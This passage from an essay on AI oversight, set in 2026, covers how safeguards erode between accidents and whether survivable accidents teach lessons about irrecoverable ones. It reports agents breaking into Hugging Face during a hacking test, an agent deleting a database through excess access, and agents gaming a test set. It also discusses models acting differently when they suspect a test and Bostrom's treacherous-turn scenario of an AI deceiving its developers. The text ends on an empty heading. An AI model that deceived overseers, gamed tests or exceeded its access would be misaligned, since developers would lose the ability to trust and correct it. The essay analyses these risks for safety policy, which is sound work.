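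A response as fast as the one to Chernobyl would have produced binding international conventions by late December 2026. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports that speakers at a Harvard Law School forum in November were still discussing what the incident revealed about how government should respond. The events of 2026 therefore support the hopeful side on how quickly companies react and, so far, the sceptics on how quickly governments do.

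### Rules that take years

The organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers time skilled people on mostly software tasks, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

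The table applies that rate to the time countries have taken to negotiate agreements.

| Agreement | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| Treaty banning landmines | 14 months | 15 times |
| Ozone treaty, from the discovery of the hole | 2 years | 100 times |
| Pandemic agreement | Over 3 years | Over 1,000 times |

The larger figures should be treated with caution. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.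 In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's models completed, according to the company's figures for its own internal research work.

Models also improve at different speeds in different kinds of work, and fastest where a computer can check the answer, which includes much of hacking. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rules about isolating models will therefore probably go out of date sooner than rules about tasks that depend on judgement.

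This should make cycles shorter, because the safety margin shrinks faster even if nobody relaxes a check. In the sawtooth model, the median quiet period falls from 17 quarters to about 11 when oversight loses 20 per cent of its value each quarter instead of 10. Late rules could also produce swings like those of the developer whose responses took effect two years late, except that each rule would by then apply to a model nobody used.

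Researchers could detect this by counting how many generations of models pass between each new rule and the first serious incident it fails to cover. They could also measure the time between incidents of similar severity, but they would need to adjust for growth in AI use. As *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out, raw incident counts will probably make AI look more hazardous when it is only more common.

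### Lessons that belong to old models

After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI developers, who respond to strange behaviour by retraining a model until it becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Chatbots' flattery of users was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which they had worsened users' delusions.

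Retraining improves a model but doesn't necessarily teach its developer anything that applies to the next one. If each new model brings back some old problems, each restoration will recover a little less than the one before. In the sawtooth model, this turned the cycle into a slow decline.

The objection is strongest for faults inside a model. If a developer removes a network connection, it stays removed whichever model is tested next. Some lessons about training also carry over to new models. Alexander cites David Spies, who examined ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests the OpenAI agents were taking. Each task had an intended solution, but an agent could find another way in and fail without being told which solution counted. Spies argues that this rewarded agents for stealing the answers. If he is right, a better-designed test would help with any future model.

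An investigator could classify each new incident as either a repeat, which an earlier fix should have prevented, or a new kind of incident. If the share of repeats jumps whenever developers replace their models, the restoration of oversight is becoming shallower. If most repeats involve behaviour and few involve isolation, developers should rely more on isolation. This sorting requires detailed reports, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that how people define and classify incidents determines which ones they record and how well they can analyse them.

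### When rivals do not respond

Cycles grow longer if developers respond to each other's accidents, as in the two-developer version of the sawtooth model. They grow shorter if only the developer that had the accident tightens its checks and competition then pushes it to relax them.

Alexander doubts that one company could do much alone. He estimates that removing any single developer from the race would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and computers would move to rivals. The company would also lose its influence over the others. The letter from AI employees was partly a way round this, since it let each company see that people at its rivals might accept a slowdown too. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the publication Transformer, points out that rivalry between the United States and China is harder to solve, because each country would need a way to verify that the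 other was keeping to an agreement.

Developers can also learn from an accident only if they hear about it in enough detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That study was about research speed, but a developer could have the same reason to withhold the details of an accident, since they may reveal how it trains its models. The law only partly solves this problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that European rules required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for similar incidents in future.

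The effect of rivalry would show up in the dates of policy changes. Accidents are restoring oversight across the industry if developers that had no accident tighten their rules within a few months of another developer's accident and keep them tight for as long as that developer does. The searches that Anthropic and others made of their own records in 2026 were a step in that direction. Competition is shortening the cycle if rivals leave their rules unchanged and the developer that had the accident loosens its own after the rivals' next releases.

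### The price of going back

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and staff check one in 20, spending a minute on each. That takes about 83 hours a day, or 12 people. After an accident the company decides to check one in five, which takes 48 people, 36 more than before. If the agents take ten times as many actions by the time of the next accident, the same increase in checking will require about 360 more people. Managers who approved the first increase may well refuse the second.

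The company could instead stop using agents while it fixes the problem, but this also delays its work more as it relies on them more. Newsroom America describes METR's study as suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. At that rate, two weeks without AI would set a developer back about a week, compared with little more than a day if AI made its work only 10 per cent faster.

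Dependence on AI should therefore make each restoration of oversight weaker, at least for human review. Automated monitoring is less affected because its cost grows with computing rather than staff, so it could keep pace with a growing number of agents. Human review could keep declining while automated monitoring continues to rise and fall with accidents.

Developers could check whether accidents still restore oversight as strongly by recording the share of actions that people review in the month after each serious incident. A decline in this share across incidents of similar severity would show that restoration is getting weaker. The length of pauses is a rougher guide because a shorter pause can also reflect a less serious incident, as with OpenAI's slightly shorter pause in September.

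### Reviewers who have lost the skill

Programmers who approve an agent's code all day and no longer write any will probably get worse at spotting subtle mistakes, and new staff may never have learned how. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous actions they check today and 40 per cent in five years, a company that restores full review then will catch no more of them than it would by checking half of all actions now.

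This could make the decline irreversible. A company with enough money can hire more reviewers within months, but training people to understand the work takes years. If every developer has relied on agents, there are few experienced people to hire. The Westray mine tried to make up for lost coal by using inexperienced miners, and they made the danger worse.

AI systems may take over reviewing before the loss of skilled reviewers matters, and they already do many routine checks. But when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, which takes judgement, they still did worse than people. Deciding whether an agent's odd behaviour is dangerous can also take judgement. For now, if skilled reviewers were lost, software could only partly replace them.

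Developers can test reviewers as they would test monitors, by planting a few harmful actions among the requests. They would learn most by comparing people who did the work themselves before agents took it over with people hired since. If the newer reviewers catch far fewer of the harmful actions, the company should start training them before an accident, because it won't be able to restore review quickly after one.

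## What survivable accidents can teach about irrecoverable ones

Even if developers fully restored their oversight after every survivable accident, the cycle could still end in disaster. Restoring oversight requires people who are alive, in control of their AI systems and able to change them. An irrecoverable accident, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, would leave no one able to restore it.

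In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people cannot learn to handle existential risks, whether from AI or other sources, by trial and error, because nobody would get a second attempt. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Trial and error worked for epidemics, car accidents and volcanic eruptions because these happened many times and humanity as a whole survived them. For existential risks, Bostrom argued, people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

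Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but at the time nobody could have safely settled the question by setting off a bomb.

### One irrecoverable accident among many

Bostrom's argument is about the irrecoverable accident. A cycle of erosion and restoration contains many accidents, most of them survivable. If *q* is the share of accidents that are irrecoverable, the chance of at least one among *n* accidents is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table also covers cases where *q* changes from one accident to the next.

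| Share of accidents that are irrecoverable | Chance of at least one in 5 accidents | Chance of at least one in 10 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each time | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 10% each time | 41% | 65% |
| 2% at first, doubling with each accident | 51% | 100% |
| 2% at first, halving with each accident | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The share could double each time if every accident involves a more capable model with wider access than the last, or halve if developers respond to each accident by closing off the worst outcomes, for instance by keeping backups that no agent can reach. If the share halves each time, the total chance of an irrecoverable accident stays below 4 per cent, however many accidents follow. The total approaches 100 per cent if the share stays constant at any level above zero.

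In the sawtooth model, where every accident restores full oversight, an accident happens about every four and a half years. If one in ten accidents is irrecoverable, disaster is more likely than not within about 45 years, or ten accidents. An organisation that always kept full oversight would have about a 6 per cent chance of disaster over the same period. Restoring oversight after an accident delays the next one, but does not by itself make it more likely to be survivable.

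Some repairs make accidents rarer but worse, as raising the levees did in the flood models. If a developer's repairs cut the number of accidents from ten to five but raise the share that are irrecoverable from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one irrecoverable accident rises from about 10 to 23 per cent.

Nobody can measure *q* for AI by counting, because no irrecoverable accident has happened. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 survivable accidents would show only that *q* is probably below 3 per cent. If *q* were 3 per cent, the chance of at least one irrecoverable accident in the next ten would be 26 per cent.

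### When small accidents are precursors

Small accidents can provide evidence about large ones if the same process causes both. Bostrom gives the example of meteors. Small ones hit the Earth often enough for scientists to count them, and the counts help them estimate how often a much larger one will hit. Suppose a hazard produces 100 events of size 1 each year, ten of size 10 and one of size 100. A reasonable estimate is that an event of size 1,000 happens once in ten years, even if nobody has seen one. Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

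Engineered systems give a second kind of warning, because a large accident usually requires several safeguards to fail. For example, an AI agent might be able to do serious harm only if it gets past a monitor, an isolated network and a person who approves its actions. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a million attempts. On average, a developer would see about 29,000 failures of a single safeguard and about 300 failures of two before the first failure of all three. Counting these smaller failures, called precursors, gives a rough estimate of how likely the large accident is.

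The calculation depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose that in one attempt in 10,000, a single fault disables all three at once, perhaps because they run on the same software. Each safeguard would then fail in 1.01 per cent of attempts instead of 1 per cent, so the record of small failures would look almost the same. But all three would fail together about once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in a million.

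The failures of 2026 were partly precursors in this sense. The excessive access that let an agent delete the PocketOS database could let another destroy a hospital's records, and a more dangerous model could have left OpenAI's test environment by the same route as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But neither case involved a model that had a reason to wait until it could defeat good safeguards and had become able to do so. Failures involving such a model would have causes that were absent in earlier, weaker models.

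In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past events the "Lucretius problem". They sort possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. With a new medicine, people have already imagined nearly everything that could go wrong. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so a regulator mainly has to find out how often the medicine causes it. With advanced AI, the list of things that could go wrong is itself incomplete.

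Carpenter and colleagues take a partial remedy from terrorism insurance. An American government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write many detailed AI disaster scenarios of this kind while insurers estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An estimate based only on past events in effect gives everything else a probability of zero, so even rough figures could be an improvement. But these figures would still be judgements, and for irrecoverable accidents no later event could correct them in time.

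A reassuring result can also go out of date as models become more capable. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and language models made little difference to how well they did. That result could not show how much later models would help the same teams.

### Learning that smarter systems are safer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a society that learns carefully from its accidents but draws a misleading lesson. AI systems gradually take over driving, factory work and some military tasks. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a military drone kills civilians. Investigators find that the systems made errors of judgement, and engineers build better ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

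Researchers then develop a much more general AI. They test it in an isolated environment, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. By now the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, large industries depend on AI, and the test results look excellent, so the researchers release it. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it pursues its own goals. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

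The investigators in this story make no mistakes about the accidents they study. Suppose the first model has 1,000 accidents a year through poor judgement and each new model halves the number, so the fourth has 125. Suppose also that models begin to act on goals that conflict with their developers' only when they are capable enough to succeed, and that the fifth model is the first to reach that point. The records of the first four would contain no evidence of this behaviour, and anyone who extended the trend would expect the fifth to be the safest yet.

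Deception makes this worse but is not essential. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it is. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. In another of his examples, an AI expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, so it malfunctions in a way that leads them to a false but encouraging explanation. They shut it down, and their investigation of the accident makes them trust the next system more than they should.

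Under Bostrom's scenario, an AI could still earn trust by passing tests that a deceiver would often fail, for instance because the deceiver cannot recognise the test or because the tester examines the model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. By Bayes' rule, a pass should barely change the tester's opinion if a safe AI and a patient deceiver would both almost certainly pass. The scenario therefore gives a reason to choose tests carefully, but it is not evidence that any existing model is deceiving its developers.

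The first of those conditions has become harder to meet, because by 2026 models often suspected that a task was a test. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2 per cent of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 900 of 1,000 test tasks, it will break the rules in about two of the other 100. Testers would report a rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use, assuming the model believes ordinary tasks are real.

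A model can suspect it is being tested without hiding anything, because test tasks are often artificial and a well-behaved model can notice that. To see whether suspicion matters, researchers can compare tasks where a model says it suspects a test with tasks where it does not. If the model breaks the rules equally often in both, its suspicion probably makes little difference. But this works only while models write their suspicions down, because tasks where a model silently suspects a test would be counted in the wrong group.

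### Partial and visible failures

The main reply to Bostrom is that the first failures of dangerous systems will be partial and visible. A model that tries to hide what it is doing before it is good at hiding will probably get caught. It also has to judge when it is strong enough to stop pretending, and models misjudge many things. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were quite unlike Bostrom's patient deceiver, since they broke the rules during a test and some wrote openly about what they were doing.

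Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), two economists at MIT, think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models was premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, is dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion weakens their claim about harm a little and supports their claim about learning.

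How much warning people get depends on how many models fall between the first that tries to conceal something and the first that reliably succeeds. Suppose there are four such models, each makes one serious attempt, and the chance of catching it falls from 90 per cent to 63, then 37, then 10. The chance that people catch at least one attempt is 98 per cent. If developers jump straight to the last model, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Large steps between models are therefore more dangerous than small ones, even if they end at the same place. The pace of progress also matters, because people need time to work out what a failure means before the next model arrives.

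It also matters what developers do with the failures they catch. Imagine 100 training runs, ten of which produce a model that conceals a harmful goal. Testers catch nine of the ten, and the developer discards them. Only one of the remaining 91 models is dangerous, so the average model is much safer. But the tests could not catch that one, and repeating them will not find it. If the developer instead retrains the nine until they pass, the retraining may remove the harmful goal from some and only make others better at passing.

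The reply is probably right that there will be warnings, but it is weaker on what they will teach. Lessons from failures of isolation, access control and monitoring carry over to stronger systems, because the same safeguards have to hold against them. Visible failures provide much less evidence about how a model will behave once those safeguards can no longer stop it, which is when an accident would be irrecoverable.

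### What survivors can infer

Accident records also leave out cases that nobody survived to report. A pilot can report a near-collision only after avoiding the collision. Aviation investigators fill this gap by examining the wreckage, but nobody would be left to investigate an accident that killed all of humanity.

Scientists use the past frequency of natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars to estimate how often they happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that these estimates are biased, because people can only find themselves on a planet whose history allowed them to exist, so the record will contain too few of the catastrophes that would have prevented their existence.

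*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with the asteroid, between 10 and 20 kilometres across, that struck about 65 million years ago and is the leading explanation for a mass extinction. Only impacts within a certain range of sizes could have led to human beings. The paper also uses a toy model to measure the bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". Suppose a catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening in our past, and a 10 per cent chance of leaving a world in which people could appear. Among the worlds where people appear, only 9 per cent have had the catastrophe. The true chance is 5.5 times the chance people would infer from their own history, so the parameter is 5.5. Inferences from the past become unreliable once the parameter rises above 1, and nearly useless when it is much higher.

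In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion. He accepts that some histories are impossible to observe but calls the shadow "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He argues that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, including the fact that life has survived. Long survival is itself evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, and this cancels the bias.

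An example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the past divides into 100 equal periods, two of which had a catastrophe, and each catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in each period. The probability of surviving with exactly this record is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸. The 10 per cent chances contribute only a constant factor, so the best estimate of *p* is 2 per cent, the observed rate. Someone who takes survival for granted instead divides by the probability of surviving all 100 periods, (1 − 0.9*p*)¹⁰⁰, which raises the best estimate to 17 per cent.

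Thomas's treatment looks more convincing. A patient who wakes after an operation has evidence that it was not very dangerous. The patient could not have observed a fatal outcome, but that alone is not a reason to disregard the evidence.

Researchers can also look for evidence that the effect does not bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and more generally how often cosmic events destroy planets. The Earth's survival cannot settle this, according to the paper, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet however often such events happened. The paper instead uses the date when our civilisation arose. If such events were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, before something destroyed their planets. Our late arrival therefore limits how frequent these events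 can be.

The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, because some irrecoverable AI accidents would leave survivors. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes outcomes in which humanity survives with its prospects permanently reduced, and people who had lost control of AI might fully understand what had happened. The absence of such an accident so far is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely one is. It is still weak evidence, because AI models change every few months, whereas asteroids arrive at a fairly steady rate over millions of years.

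### Learning by deploying or by waiting

If survivable failures teach something, it might be best to use AI widely and early, so that its problems come out while they are small. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies when this is right, using a two-period model. A technology brings a benefit *b* in each period of full use, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. A planner decides how widely to use it in each period and gives the second period a slightly lower weight, *δ*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of its use.

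Suppose the planner can abandon the technology after the first period. Full use then brings *b* − *μd* in the first period and *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* in the second, because the planner continues only if no harm has appeared. Full use is worthwhile if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoff.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is 49 per cent. If the planner could learn nothing, the limit would be *b*/*d*, or 33 per cent. Between these limits, the chance to learn justifies using a technology that the planner expects to do net harm in the first period.

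Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster arrives at a random time, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster once the danger looks small.

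In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. The estimated probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 per cent a year to 2.6, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8. Adoption should start more slowly for a more productive technology because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run gains.

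Acemoglu and Lensman chose these values to illustrate the model and acknowledge great uncertainty about the real ones. They also recognise that early use may speed up learning, a possibility their model leaves out. Gans puts both kinds of learning into the two-period model, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows how widely the planner should use the technology in the first period. It uses the same invented values as before and assumes that, if the technology is harmful, waiting one period has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the harm.

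| Chance that the technology is harmful | Learning by deploying, reversible | Learning by deploying, irreversible | Learning by waiting, reversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | 59% | Full | None |
| 35% | Full | 46% | None | None |
| 45% | Full | None | None | None |

At 30 per cent, a planner who cannot reverse course holds back, either partly or completely. At 35 per cent, a planner should use the technology a little, even when this is irreversible, if deploying it is the only way to find out whether it is safe. If tests can reveal the harm without wide use, the planner should wait.

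In these models, "irreversible" means only that the planner has to live with the damage in the second period. The planner survives and loses nothing else. Suppose instead that the first sign of harm is the irrecoverable accident. The planner then discovers the harm too late to stop, so the discovery has no value, and the limit on the chance of harm falls back to *b*/*d*, as though learning were impossible. The damage would also be far larger. If it were 1,000 times the benefit of a period's use, the planner should use the technology only if the chance of harm is below 0.1 per cent.

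### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides each period how far to develop a technology, and it can pause development but not reverse it. Information arrives both as the technology advances and as time passes, and some side effects appear only after the technology has advanced and time has passed. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but worries less about the harm, either because others bear part of the damage or because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

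The regulator's best policy is to set a maximum level for the technology in each period, equal to the level it would choose if it were developing the technology itself with the information it has. The company can choose any level up to that limit. The limit rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news.

The limit works even if the company knows things that the regulator doesn't. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, it does what the regulator would have done. If it goes more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying, and since the company worries less than the rest of society, society should want the slower pace too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the regulator would never want to abandon only the adaptive limit and rules equivalent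 to it.

Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a firm limit works better than a tax that only makes development more expensive. It looks for the pattern of learning that would do the most harm under each policy. Under such a tax, the worst pattern is a long period in which nothing happens, after which each further stage without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop. There is no limit to how badly this can turn out. The danger grows much as it does when a quiet period wears away a safety margin, except that in this case the company is reasoning correctly and the fault lies in what it stands to gain.

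The 2026 paper proves what form the limit should take but leaves open how high it should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. The right level depends on how much the regulator expects to learn before serious harm begins, which is the main unknown for irrecoverable accidents. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for another benefit of going slowly, that people may use the time to make the technology safer.

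*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the value of slowing down when the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control over AI. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety research reduces both in the meantime.

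In Gan's numerical scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed, a figure based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. If a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes its original pace, the chance falls to 8 per cent. That assumes safety research is about 70 per cent as productive as the scenario's central estimate, but nobody has measured its productivity. People therefore learn little from waiting if they don't use the time for research, or if the research doesn't work.

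The choice between deploying and waiting depends on several things that people often call reversibility, including whether a developer can withdraw the technology. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did with some of its research models in July 2026. The argument for learning by deploying is much weaker for a model whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall it. A model can also become harder to withdraw as a company comes to depend on it.

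Another is whether withdrawing the technology would end the harm. Switching off an agent that deletes files stops the deletions, but it would not stop an engineered virus that the agent had already helped somebody to release. The last is whether the first sign of danger arrives early enough to act on. Gans's argument for early use holds only if all three answers are favourable, which is plausible for a coding assistant that sometimes breaks software. For a model that might be able to escape its developers' control, nobody knows whether the warning would come in time, and the developer cannot safely find out by deploying the model. That favours a limit that rises only as tests and research provide evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar policy for uncertain technologies in general, in which a regulator first decides whether a system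 needs a trial in a restricted setting and then uses the results to release or withdraw it. Such a trial could still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested.

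## Keeping oversight steady without waiting for an accident

In the sawtooth model, only an accident restores oversight. Several older industries have tried to act before one happens, and some of their methods have lasted for decades. AI developers and governments began copying a few of these methods in 2026, largely because of the Hugging Face incident, so their versions have not yet been through a quiet period.

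### Reports of near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

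The system lets people respond to a danger before a visible failure, but it can't show whether the danger is growing, because people choose what to report. Airlines therefore also analyse flight recordings, which capture events such as unstable approaches whether or not the crew mentions them. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers and the government set out to cut the risk of dying in an American airline crash by 80 per cent in ten years, and reported a fall of 83 per cent. Better equipment, such as alarms for high ground ahead, accounts for some of the fall. For almost 16 years after February 2009, no US passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person.

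In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found in existing flight records that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about once every two weeks. The FAA had these near misses on record but had not treated them as warnings, and it had left the helicopter route where it was.

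### Inspection by other companies

A near miss also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

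That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives learn each other's. The industry's mutual insurer charges poorly graded plants more, so a company pays for an eroding safety margin long before it has an accident. The companies also had a strong reason to watch each other, because another accident at any plant might have shut down every plant.

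In 1980 American reactors produced 56 per cent of the electricity they could have by running non-stop. By 2000 they produced 88 per cent, and automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. No American power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. By the 3/*n* rule, each reactor's yearly chance of one is probably below about 1 in 1,300.

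It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every company joined, so there is no comparison group, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules at the same time. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but real change came only after operators slept on duty and the NRC ordered the plant shut in 1987. Production pressure also helped, because an emergency shutdown costs a plant days of sales. The economist Catherine Hausman found that output rose and safety improved when about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. AI developers have less of this incentive when a failure harms only outsiders.

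Inspections also missed serious erosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold the pressure. Acid deposits had been visible for years, and the owner had persuaded the NRC to let the plant run for about six weeks past the date by which the agency wanted an inspection.

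Critics of nuclear regulation complain, conversely, that rules written after Three Mile Island only tightened. Regulators have little reason to remove a rule, because they are blamed for accidents but not for plants that never get built. Plants under construction in 1979 did become much slower and more expensive to finish. But companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and some rules later loosened. From the 1980s the NRC had to show that most new requirements for existing plants were worth their cost, and in the 1990s it let plants test some equipment less often where calculations showed little added risk. The industry's safety record therefore doesn't depend on rules that never loosen.

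### Requirements that rise in good times

Bank regulators have tried to design rules that tighten during long calm periods instead of loosening. Under the Basel III agreement of 2010, national authorities can require banks to hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and release it in a crisis. The guide for setting this requirement compares total credit, as a share of national income, with its long-run trend. The extra requirement is zero until credit is 2 percentage points above trend, then rises in a straight line to 2.5 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets at 10 points above. Banks normally get a year to comply with an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

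Spain had tried something similar from 2000, when it made banks set aside reserves for loan losses that had not yet happened. Economists compared banks that the rule affected to different degrees and found that those with larger buffers lent more to firms in the downturn. But the reserves were much too small for the crash that followed, and in 2012 Spain needed about €41 billion of European loans to rescue its banks. The authorities had lowered the ceiling on the reserves in 2005, in the middle of a housing boom.

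The Basel buffer also depends on regulators raising it. The Bank of England had set it at 1 per cent when COVID-19 arrived, cut it to zero and later raised it to 2 per cent. The Federal Reserve had never raised its buffer above zero when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, although the bank had tripled in size.

An AI version would tie oversight to growth. A developer might have to add a reviewer for every set number of agent actions, or use a fixed share of its computing power for monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring already grows with the amount of work it covers, so nobody has to ask for a bigger budget after ten quarters without an incident. A developer could still weaken such a rule by counting fewer actions as ones that need checking.

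### Whistleblowers and the revolving door

Employees who speak out can interrupt the erosion of safety margins. Bhardwaj and Akkermans simulated a company that avoided a disaster when insiders spoke out earlier. They recommend rewarding and protecting whistleblowers and limiting the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they oversee.

The best measurements of whistleblowing come from fraud cases rather than safety cases. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors had. In cases where the employee was named, 82 per cent were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds.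 Rewards may do less to expose the slow erosion of safety margins, because people like the Alaska Airlines mechanics see it as normal work.

Limits on changing jobs also have a drawback. Most people who understand advanced AI models learned to do so at a developer, so a regulator that refused to hire from developers, or banned its own staff from joining one later, would struggle to recruit.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. It does not clearly protect what an employee says to an outside evaluator, which is part of the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

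### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

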